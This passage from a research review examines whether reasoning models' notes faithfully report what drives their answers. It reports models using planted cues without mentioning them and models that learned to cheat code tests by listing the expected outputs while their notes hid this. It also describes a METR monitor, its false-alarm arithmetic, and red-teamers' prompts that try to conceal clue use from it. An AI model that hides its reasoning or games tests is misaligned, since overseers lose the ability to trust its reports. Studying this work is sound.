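| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 13% | 94.7% |
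| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 16% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 20% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 20% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 21% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 24% | 98.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 27% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 28% | 67.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 30% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 30% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 38% | 37.1% |

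Model size explains little of this. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have about the same number of parameters, but their rates differ by almost 25 percentage points. The newer DeepSeek and Qwen models each did better than the older model from the same family. Young concludes that training method and model family matter more than scale. This is plausible, but the 12 models differ in too many ways to show which part of the training is responsible.

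But a model's average acknowledgment rate can be misleading for a particular cue. GPT-OSS-120B has the second-highest average, yet it acknowledged the supposed earlier answer in only 16.7% of cases. When its notes don't mention a cue, the estimated chance that the cue influenced the answer falls from 50% to 13% using the average rate, but only to 45% using the rate for the supposed earlier answer. Developers rarely know in advance which kind of influence to worry about.

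Every cue in the study also pointed to a wrong answer. A model that works through the question will often notice that the cue conflicts with its own working, and may need to mention the cue to explain why it followed it. It has no such need when the two agree. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The colleague's correct figure in the train example is a helpful hint, so the rates in the table may be too high for cases like it.

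### Notes and answers

Every model Young tested had a wide gap between its notes and its answers, like the one described earlier for GPT-OSS-120B. On average across the models, a keyword search found cue words in about 87.5% of the notes and 28.6% of the answers. The figures were 97.8% and 3.0% for Step-3.5-Flash. DeepSeek-R1 had one of the smallest gaps, at 95.5% and 72.5%.

Young describes this as suppression and compares it to models that behave differently when they believe nobody is watching. That reads a lot into the data, because the prompt told the model to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter leaves out the professor along with everything else. To show suppression, a study would need answers that explain the choice at length and still omit the cue. Either way, a developer who sees only the answers learns little when one doesn't mention the cue. At a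 mention rate of 28.6%, the omission lowers the estimated probability that the cue influenced the answer from 50% to only 42%.

### What counts as a mention

Young's two methods give different results because they test for different things. The keyword search accepts any phrase that refers to the cue, such as "the professor said", and passes the case to the panel only if it finds none. The Claude judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the cue. Suppose the notes read, "The professor thinks B. Let me work it out," and then argue for B. The search counts this as an acknowledgement, but the judge may decide that the argument doesn't depend on the professor's opinion.

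*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper on the same 10,276 cases, added another classifier, whose overall rate fell between those of the other two. Agreement between classifiers on the professor cue was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, the keyword search found cue words in 99.3% of Qwen3.5-27B's notes overall, but the judge counted only 24.2% of its notes as acknowledging the professor.

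The figures in *Lie to Me* make it hard to accept the paper's claim that the ranking of the models is stable across its two methods. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. The rank correlation between the methods is about 0.67, so they rank the very good and very bad models similarly but differ on much of the middle.

The judges also read only 4,000 characters of each set of notes, or roughly 1,000 tokens of English. OLMo-3-7B-Think's notes had a median length of 3,818 tokens, so the judges typically read about a quarter of what that model wrote and could have missed an acknowledgement near the end.

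Cue wording also matters. DeepSeek-R1 had a mention rate of 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for acknowledgement. METR also found that small changes to how a prompt presented its clues affected the results. A mention rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, cue, wording and judge, and developers can't assume it holds for the model in general.

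The developer also needs to know how often the same models mention a cue that doesn't change their answer. The study doesn't measure this, because Young classified the notes only where the cue had changed the answer. If the cue is as conspicuous as a Stanford professor, the models could mention it nearly every time. If so, a mention would be almost no evidence about whether the professor changed the answer, and the absence of a mention would not lower the estimate in the way calculated above.

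### Is leaving out a cue the same as misreporting?

All these studies count notes as unfaithful if they omit a cue that influenced the answer. Some researchers object that people also leave things out when they explain a decision, and that nobody calls every such explanation false.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made the objection in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024). To check whether notes reflect the way a model reached its answer, one would need to know how it reached the answer, and for language models nobody does. The experiments therefore test something easier, namely whether the answer depends on any information besides the notes. The two can come apart. On an easy question, a model may settle the answer at once and then describe its reasoning accurately, although the answer never depended on the description. Notes could also determine the answer completely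 through a hidden code that has nothing to do with their apparent argument. (The author later called the post's account of Turpin and colleagues confused, but stood by its conclusions.)

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) ran experiments based on the objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* The title responds to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which warns that notes can mislead people who treat them as explanations. Zaman and Srivastava argue that notes are bound to be incomplete because they compress a computation spread across a whole network into a few sentences. Their main experiments used three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of fairly easy questions. By the usual test, at least 80% of the notes failed to mention a cue that had changed the answer.

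They then ran other tests on the same notes. First, they replaced the notes with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. They also retrained the model to forget a single step of its notes, then checked whether the answer it gave without notes changed. For one of the models, at least half of the notes they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Notes can therefore contribute to an answer, or state something the answer relies on, without mentioning the cue.

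The most direct evidence separates two routes by which a cue can act. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the cued answer. Zaman and Srivastava compared

direct effect = *p*(question with cue, original notes) − *p*(question without cue, original notes)

indirect effect = *p*(question without cue, notes written under the cue) − *p*(question without cue, original notes)

In the test for the indirect effect, the model answers without seeing the cue, using notes that it wrote while the cue was present but that don't mention it. With the professor cue, these notes still raised the probability of the cued answer for every model and every set of questions. The cue therefore affected the answer partly by changing the argument in the notes.

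This is good evidence that such notes affect the answer, but it is little help to a developer who wants to know about the cue. If the colleague's figure prompted the correction in the train example, it too affected the answer through the notes, and a reader would see only an ordinary mistake.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 sets of notes for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch of *k* would mention the cue. With the professor cue, this chance was close to 90% for one model in batches of 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two. For cues in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, larger batches made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava interpreted the rise with batch size as a sign that the notes were incomplete, since a model that never reports a cue would not start to do so with more samples.

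Repeated sampling could largely account for the 90% figure. If each set of notes had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, a batch of 16 would contain at least one mention 89% of the time. A developer with a single set of notes would still have only a 13% chance of seeing a mention. The abstract also attributes many of the missing mentions to tight token limits, but the experiment drew more samples and did not allow longer ones. The result does suggest that a developer who doubts an answer can ask the same question 16 times and look for a cue in any of the notes, though this check would seldom have worked for two of the three kinds of cue.

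Zaman and Srivastava claim only that notes aren't proven unfaithful by leaving out the cue, and they are right. Whether the notes count as "unfaithful" matters less to a developer than it does in the dispute. Innocent and deceptive omissions lower the mention rate equally, and because either is possible, a missing mention is weak evidence that the model didn't use the cue. The distinction matters more when the developer decides what to do next, because longer or repeated notes may fix an incomplete account but are unlikely to fix an omission that the model learned in training.

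### Clues that a model cannot use without writing

A model can use a cue such as "the professor thinks B" without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the cue. METR tested cues that are hard to use, to see whether notes are more reliable when a model needs them for its computation.

To make lucky guesses almost impossible, METR first collected 199 difficult mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model then answered correctly with a clue in the prompt, it had almost certainly used the clue. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B.

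The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to small puzzles. One clue imitated a programmer's record of a change and gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002, so a model has to count the sentence's 54 characters to get 4,056. To grade the clues, METR showed each one to the model without the mathematics problem and told the model to reply immediately with a number. METR classed a clue as requiring notes if the model was right at most 1% of the time, and as trivial if it was right at least 99% of the time. The three clues METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model.

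METR then judged the notes by two standards. Under strict faithfulness, the notes must mention that the model is using a clue. Relaxed faithfulness also allows notes that show every major step of working out the clue. In METR's example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7. These notes meet only the relaxed standard, because they show the calculation but misstate where the numbers came from. Notes attributing the answer to divine inspiration meet neither standard.

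The notes were unreliable by the strict standard, even for complex clues, but almost always faithful by the relaxed standard when the model needed the notes. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required notes, METR found three in which the notes plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Those three may be mislabelled, because a model that failed a problem ten times might have solved it on the next attempt.

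The runs provide less evidence than their number suggests, because METR ran each clue with several models, several prompts and about 100 problems. On average, only about 55 clues required notes, and many of those were built from the same templates. METR checked by hand only the runs that its automatic judge had flagged, so METR could have missed unfaithful notes that the judge passed. The judge had agreed with a person on all 105 runs in a test sample, but only four of those runs were unfaithful.

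One exception shows a weakness in the test of whether a model needs notes. To use the clue, the model had to add 59 to the length of the same Latin sentence. In its notes, it discussed the original mathematics problem, tried a few small cases, and stopped. It then answered 113, the number the clue gives. METR had measured what the model could do when it had to answer immediately. But a model that writes 1,000 tokens about something else runs its network 1,000 times, and could work on the clue in the background. In preliminary trials with meaningless filler text, METR found no significant benefit of this kind, but it recommends that future tests allow for the possibility.

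### What an alarm is worth

A developer usually doesn't know whether a system used a clue, so METR also built a detector. It gave OpenAI's o3 model the mathematics problem, the notes and the answer, but neither the clue nor the original prompt, and asked whether the other model had used outside help. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used the clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the clue was trivial, where notes often failed both standards of faithfulness. A number that appears in the middle of a proof without being derived looks suspicious even if the notes never mention the clue.

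The value of an alarm depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 runs and the detector performs as well as it did in METR's test. In a million runs, it would catch 993 of the 1,000 bad ones and raise 37,962 false alarms, or 3.8% of the other 999,000 runs. About 2.5% of the 38,955 alarms would be correct.

The detector is still useful as a first filter. It cuts a million runs to about 39,000 that need review, and a run that raises no alarm has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being bad. But for half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.8% to about 0.1%. The rate was 0.05% on the data METR used to develop the detector, which would make about two in three alarms correct. It rose on new prompts, and 12 of the 32 false alarms came from a single prompt that told the model to think like a caveman. A developer would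 therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic.

METR's comparison may also have made detection too easy. The runs without clue use had no clue in the prompt, so the test does not measure how often the detector would wrongly flag a model that read a clue and ignored it. The two groups also had different prompts, and the prompts that pushed models to use clues left odd traces in the models' notes.

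METR hired expert prompt writers from the company Gray Swan, who spent 119 hours testing whether models could hide their use of a clue. One of their prompts told the model to cry "Eureka" and give the answer without elaborating. Another told it to act as a caveman who feels numbers in the trees and stars, and a third asked for three layers of encoding. These prompts lowered faithfulness on easy clues but not on hard ones. They never produced notes that reliably fooled the detector, because the attempts at concealment looked strange. METR tried only prompts, and training might work better, so it does not conclude that the models are incapable of hiding their reasoning.

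### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

*Lie to Me* reviews work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for unfaithful notes on ordinary questions. They used pairs of questions that cannot have the same answer, such as whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe and whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine, and asked each in a separate conversation. If a model repeatedly answers yes to both and supports each answer with a sensible-looking argument about river lengths, something other than the lengths must be affecting its answers, perhaps a tendency to say yes that the notes don't mention.

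The method avoids artificial cues, but it reveals less about the cause. A contradiction shows that at least one of the two arguments is wrong without showing which, and a model that is unsure of the facts may contradict itself by chance. Researchers therefore have to repeat each question and check whether the answers consistently lean one way. They also can't calculate a mention rate, because they don't know what the notes should have mentioned. The share of such contradictions was low in absolute terms. They would matter most for systems that make thousands of attempts at a problem and keep one, since a rare bad argument then has many chances to appear.

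### Artificial cues and reluctant models

Planted cues differ from most of the influences developers worry about. Real prompts rarely contain an answer key, and Young's results come only from multiple-choice questions. An agent that writes code or runs a search is subject to many weak influences at once, and researchers have no version of the task with exactly one of them removed.

Newer models also tend to ignore the cues. According to *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, a post that defends the method, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used them far less than earlier models did, and in some settings almost never. When a model rarely uses the cue, there are few cases to count, and those may be unusual. METR had the same problem, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of its clues more than 85% of the time. METR therefore used a prompt that labelled the mathematics problem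 unsolvable and presented the clue as the problem to solve. With that prompt, the Claude models used the clues at least 95% of the time, not counting clues that METR dropped, but they were following instructions and had no reason to hide anything. A system that exploits a clue against its developer's wishes may write different notes. Young reports that models that had learned to exploit cues during training mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

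*CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* tested newer models without relying on METR's clues. All of them followed simple hints without disclosing them. GPT-OSS-120B chose the hinted answer without disclosure only 3 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 38 points. Outsiders can read the raw notes of GPT-OSS-120B but not those of GPT-5.5, which may explain part of the gap. With complex hints, the models chose the hinted answer about as rarely as they did with no hint. This is weaker evidence for trusting the notes than METR's result, because a model that doesn't use a hint has nothing to disclose.

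METR expects notes to be least useful for behaviour that takes little reasoning, such as flattering a user or letting an applicant's sex affect the assessment of a résumé. It suggests that developers can sometimes make such behaviour harder. For example, a model may be able to lie in one answer without writing anything down, but if the developer questions two copies separately, both have to come up with the same lie.

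## Experiments that cut, change or remove the notes

Researchers can also keep the prompt the same and change the notes to see whether the answer changes. In the train example, they could replace "35 minutes" with "45 minutes" and let the model finish. If it then answered 3 hours 45 minutes, it was relying on the notes. If it still answered 3 hours 35 minutes, it either took the answer from somewhere else or noticed the error.

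### Four edits from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to an Anthropic assistant with 175 billion parameters and collected 100 sets of notes per question. The notes averaged four sentences, far shorter than those of recent reasoning models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the methods.

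The simplest edit is truncation. The researchers cut the notes off after each sentence in turn, asked the model for an immediate answer, and counted how often it matched the answer the model gave with its complete notes. The invented example below has 100 sets of four-sentence notes for each of two questions.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question, same answer | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
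| Easy question, same answer | 96% | 96% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

On the easy question, the model nearly always reaches the same answer without notes. On the hard one, the third sentence makes the most difference. Lanham and colleagues summarise such a curve by the area above it, which is the average shortfall from 100%. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.325 for the hard question and 0.025 for the easy one. The area cannot get close to 1, because a model that guesses among four options still matches a quarter of the time. A jump at the end of the curve may mean little, since the last sentence usually states the answer and the model can copy it.

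The researchers had another model rewrite one sentence of the assistant's notes to include a mistake, and the assistant then continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%, so it was clearly following its notes. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the assistant may have caught the mistake, and up to a fifth of the inserted sentences contained no plausible mistake.

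The next table gives the area above the curve for both edits, and the change in accuracy when the model wrote notes.

| Questions | Truncation | Mistakes | Accuracy change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | +4.4 |
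| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The notes changed the answer more than 60% of the time in algebra and less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. On the logic questions, they often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. These results matter for the earlier argument that a model is worse off if it falsifies notes it needs. How much worse off depends on *h*, the loss of accuracy from false notes. Judging roughly from the accuracy column, *h* is about 15 percentage points for algebra and 1 for logic, although false notes could do more harm than missing ones.

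The remaining two edits test whether notes help for reasons unrelated to their apparent meaning. Writing any text might help by giving the network more time to compute. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the notes with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest notes for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any set and fell slightly on some, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit in this model.

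The wording of the notes might also contain a private code. To test this, a model that had not seen the question paraphrased the opening sentences of the notes, and the assistant continued from the new version. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every set. Unlike with the other edits, stable accuracy is reassuring here, because it is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. The notes could still contain a code that survives rewording, such as the order in which they discuss the options.

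### Notes the model did not need

Lanham and colleagues then measured how often notes changed the answers of models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, notes changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. The smallest models gained little from notes and probably could not use them well. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, notes mattered less as models grew and more as the problems got harder.

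*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same four tests across languages and argues that notes are more faithful in languages with fewer resources, such as training text. This would fit the pattern if models can do less without notes in those languages.

Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. The experiment shows only that larger models depend on their notes less. Notes can be accurate even when the answer does not depend on them, as nostalgebraist argued and Lanham and colleagues acknowledge. A large model may add 264 and 964 at once and then write out an addition that correctly describes how it got 1,228. Notes can also be accurate when a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, finds the answer before the notes state it.

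### Erasing a step from the network

Deleting a sentence from the notes also leaves the network's knowledge intact, so the model may work out the missing step again. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, devised the unlearning test that Zaman and Srivastava later applied to notes that omit a cue. For each sentence of the notes, the test retrains a copy of the model to make that sentence less likely. If the copy's answer without notes then changes, the network had probably been relying on what the sentence stated. A finer score records the change in probability:

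effect of step *i* = *p*(original answer, original network) − *p*(original answer, network after unlearning step *i*)

The method works only if the retraining is precise. In the Llama and Mistral models, retraining reduced the probability of the target sentence by an average of 21% to 72%, depending on the model and the question set. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.2 points, and about 95% to 98% of answers to other questions in the same set did not change.

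The few answers that did change matter more than they seem to, because Tutek and colleagues count notes as faithful if unlearning *any* sentence changes the answer. Suppose the notes have five sentences and unlearning each one changes 3% of answers by accident. If these accidents are independent, about 14% of notes would count as faithful by accident alone.

The test can also miss faithful notes, because retraining may fail to remove the step or the network may be able to reach the same answer another way. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the share of notes that pass as a lower bound on faithfulness, though accidental changes during retraining could make that share too high. Unlearning a step often changed the answer, but people did not find the steps that mattered most particularly plausible as explanations. The sentence a reader finds most convincing may therefore be one that the network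 did not rely on.

Zaman and Srivastava point out that unlearning applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its notes, which is where truncation reveals least. In those cases, unlearning can show that the notes state something the answer relied on, even though the model didn't need to write them. It is poorly suited to arithmetic and code, because the numbers and operators in one step also appear in many others. Making a network forget that 12:40 to 13:15 is 35 minutes, for example, could damage its ability to subtract other times.

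### Sufficient, complete and necessary notes

Jia, Benton and Easley wanted measures that would work on any task. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, they write P for the prompt, C for the notes and A for the answer, and set three requirements for faithful notes.

Notes are sufficient if they settle the answer:

H(A | C) is low.

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the notes leave two possible answers equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If they make one of the two 99% likely, it is 0.08 bits.

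Notes are complete if the prompt adds nothing about the answer once the notes are known:

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.

I is mutual information, here the amount by which knowing the prompt would reduce the remaining uncertainty.

Notes are necessary if the answer depends causally on them. Researchers cannot establish this from transcripts alone. They have to alter the notes and see whether the answer changes.

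I(P; A | C) can never exceed H(A | C), the entropy of the answer given the notes, so notes that fully determine the answer are always complete. The three properties are therefore not quite logically independent, contrary to what Jia, Benton and Easley say. The measurements can still disagree, partly because the entropy comes from a separate reference model.

For completeness and necessity, the paper compares the model's usual answer probabilities with those it gives when the answer cannot draw directly on the prompt or on the notes:

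KL direct effect = D(*p*(A | P, C) ‖ *p*(A | C))

KL necessity = D(*p*(A | P, C) ‖ *p*(A | P))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A low direct effect indicates that the notes are complete, and high necessity indicates that the model needed them. One weakness is that blocking the answer's direct access to the prompt leaves the activations at the notes' positions in place. The network computed those activations with access to the prompt, so they can carry information that isn't in the text of the notes.

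A second pair of measures uses gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change to each token's internal representation would affect the answer. The two measures are the prompt's share of the total estimated effect, which indicates how much the model bypassed its notes, and the notes' share, which indicates how much it used them.

To validate the measures, the paper compared two models on hard science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four AI judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on entropy and both gradient measures. KL necessity showed a clear difference in the opposite direction, since removing the notes changed Qwen3-8B's answers less. This is possibly because the hint remains in the prompt when the notes are removed, so a model can still give the hinted answer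 however openly its notes discussed it. In another experiment, KL direct effect was erratic when the model was nearly certain of its answer.

This is weak evidence that the measure works. The test used thousands of samples but compared only two models, and a useless measure would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The measure was also checked against whether the notes mention a hint, which is narrower than whether they are faithful.

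### Notes that drive the answer and leave out the reason

Notes could score perfectly on all three properties and still omit an important influence on the answer. Suppose the colleague's figure led the model to correct 45 to 35 in the train example, and the model then copied its total into the answer. The notes would be sufficient because they determine the answer, complete because the prompt adds nothing once they are known, and necessary because changing the total would change the answer, but they would not mention the colleague.

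Zaman and Srivastava measured this kind of indirect influence in notes that omitted a planted cue. Its share of the cue's total influence varied from cue to cue. A metadata tag that revealed the answer mostly influenced the model directly, while a pattern of black squares mostly influenced it through the notes.

When Qwen3-32B read its notes without the metadata tag, they made the tagged answer *less* likely. The model had followed the tag even though its notes pointed away from that answer. So notes that don't mention a cue can push the model either toward the cued answer or away from it. The study's AI judge found only 31% of the real mentions, so some of these notes may have mentioned the cue after all. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real.

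Editing the notes can show a developer that a line of argument mattered. The developer has to change the prompt as well to find out what led the model to use that argument.

### Checking the measures against known cases

Researchers have no independent record of a model's reasons, and people can't provide one by labeling notes as faithful, because they can't see the computation either. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built cases where they could be fairly sure of the reason. They gave one copy of a model the false belief that Rihanna is a researcher and another the false belief that she is a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful only to the first copy. For that copy, a good measure should score the researcher explanation higher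 than the lawyer explanation.

The next table shows how often each edit favoured the right explanation on these factual questions. Guessing would give 50%.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 75% | 42% |
| Filler text | 82% | 28% |
| Inserted mistakes | 49% | 41% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 56% |

Filler text did best on one model and worst on the other. No measure beat chance in every test across the four kinds of task. Paraphrase was the most consistent, scoring significantly above chance in five of eight tests, but it never exceeded 61%. These figures are based on changes in the answer's probability. When the researchers counted only whether the answer changed, the measures did far worse, probably because most pairs tied and ties counted as failures.

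The constructed cases also have faults. For the main results, the researchers planted the false beliefs in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. A check suggested that the model often did not adopt the planted beliefs in the analogy task, so the "faithful" explanations there may not have been faithful. The check was reassuring for the factual questions, so the inconsistent results in the table are harder to dismiss.

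One likely cause is that edited notes can be text the model would never write. A model that reads half an argument or a row of dots may change its answer because the input is strange, and Zaman and Srivastava suggest this as an explanation for the uneven truncation results. The opposite can also happen, if a model has learned to ignore odd passages but would have relied on its own notes. Paraphrases keep the text more natural. Researchers can also swap in notes that the model wrote under a different prompt, as the later study of planted cues did, but those notes may fit the new prompt badly.

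### Does improving one measure improve the others?

If all these measures tracked the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice datasets. They sampled several sets of notes per question, scored them with one measure, and trained the model either on the best set or to prefer the best set to the worst. They then applied the other measures to the trained model.

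Training towards the unlearning score improved the other scores in 47 of 55 comparisons. Those other scores covered the four edits and whether the same words in the question influenced both the notes and the answer. Training towards one of the edits improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 comparisons. Among the four edits, training towards one improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons, or two-thirds. This is limited evidence, because training with no real effect would raise a score about half the time. The gains were also small, averaging 0.013 or 0.020 depending on the training method, on scores that run from −1 to 1.

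Two of the edits seem to conflict. A model scores well on the mistake test if inserting a mistake into its notes changes its answer, and well on the paraphrase test if rewording a sentence does not. A model that reacts to any change will therefore do well on the mistake test and badly on the paraphrase test. When the researchers trained models to respond more to inserted mistakes, the paraphrase score got worse in 8 of 12 cases. Most developers would prefer a model that catches errors, but such a model will do badly on the mistake test.

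Higher scores may also reflect better justifications rather than more candour. Before training, one model recommended a spa trip as good for health, although it had argued in its notes that spas mostly offer beauty treatments. After training, it cited in its notes the fact supplied with the question, that rest improves health. The notes now support the answer, which could mean that the model uses them more, or only that it justifies itself better.

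In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) discusses this study alongside work on highlighted input words and free-text explanations, and argues that no single form of explanation or measure is enough for all tasks. The training results support this for reasoning notes. A developer who reports that notes have become "more faithful" should say which test improved and check that results on other tests did not get worse.

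Training that changes how a model learns from its notes gives somewhat more encouraging results. In one experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, models repaired faulty programs and earned rewards for passing tests they could see. They learned to cheat by writing code that listed the expected outputs. After ordinary reinforcement learning, this almost never appeared in their notes. Jia, Benton and Easley then let only the tokens in the notes directly shape the updates to the network. The models still cheated, but their notes now usually contained the list, and the entropy and gradient measures also improved.

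The effect also carried over to a cue the model had not seen in training. The researchers trained a model on mathematics without hints and then gave it wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a model with ordinary training, but its notes continued to reveal them, while the other model's notes revealed them less and less as training went on.

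## What measurements inside the network show about the notes

Editing the notes can show that an answer depends on them, but not what the network had already computed when it wrote them. In the train example, the network may have computed the answer, 3 hours 35 minutes, before it wrote the first subtraction. A developer with access to the activations can look for that answer in them, and can change them to see whether the network uses it.

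### Reading a property and testing whether the network uses it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network has registered that a piece of code is unsafe. The researcher runs the network on several hundred examples, labels each one safe or unsafe, and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers *x*. A standard probe then computes

*p*(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *b*))).

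Here *w*·*x* multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b*, but not the network itself, so that *p* is close to 1 for unsafe code and close to 0 for safe code. The researcher then tests the probe on new examples. The weights also define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises *p*.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the label, but the network may not use that information. A probe could probably recover the colleague's figure in the train example, because a network that has just read "3 hours 35 minutes" will carry some trace of those words whether or not they affect its answer. A probe may also rely on something that tends to accompany the label, such as the name of a risky function.

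To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and let the network continue. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers suppressed the internal signals for Texas and switched on signals for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", as expected if it first works out the state and then looks up the capital.

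Disturbing a network in almost any direction can change some of its answers, so researchers test random directions as controls for the chosen one. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the information played no part, because the same information may reach the answer by another route.

### Answers that the network settles before the notes state them

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how early a model's final answer becomes readable in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU test, and the harder ones from GPQA Diamond. After removing faulty questions, the researchers had 5,280 from MMLU-Redux. They trained their probes on MMLU-Redux questions and tested them on 528 other MMLU-Redux questions and 157 GPQA questions.

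The probes predicted which of four options the model would eventually choose, whether or not that option was correct. A standard probe that looked at one token at a time was right only 32% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, little better than chance. The researchers therefore used a probe that combines the activations from all tokens so far, using learned weights. They trained it on beginnings of the notes, cut off at different lengths, so that it would work at any point. Averaged over all positions, it predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice on MMLU 88% of the time.

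They compared the probe with two other methods. The first was the truncation test, which forced the model to answer at each point in the notes. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the question and the notes so far, then either named the option the model seemed to have settled on or said that the notes did not yet show one.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the notes, well before the reader could tell. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarised this by comparing how fast the methods improved over the course of the notes. For example, if the reader's accuracy rose by 60 percentage points and the probe's by 10, the difference would be about 0.5.

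| Model and questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 shows a sharp contrast between easy and hard questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap on hard questions is still about half as large as on easy ones. The probes were also less accurate on GPQA, at 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS-120B, perhaps partly because they were trained on easier questions. The lower accuracy can't explain the whole contrast, because forced answers also show it and don't use a probe.

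Smaller models settled on an answer later. On MMLU, average probe accuracy rose from 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 73% for a 32-billion-parameter version. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models often depend less on their notes, although some of the probes for the mid-sized models trained poorly.

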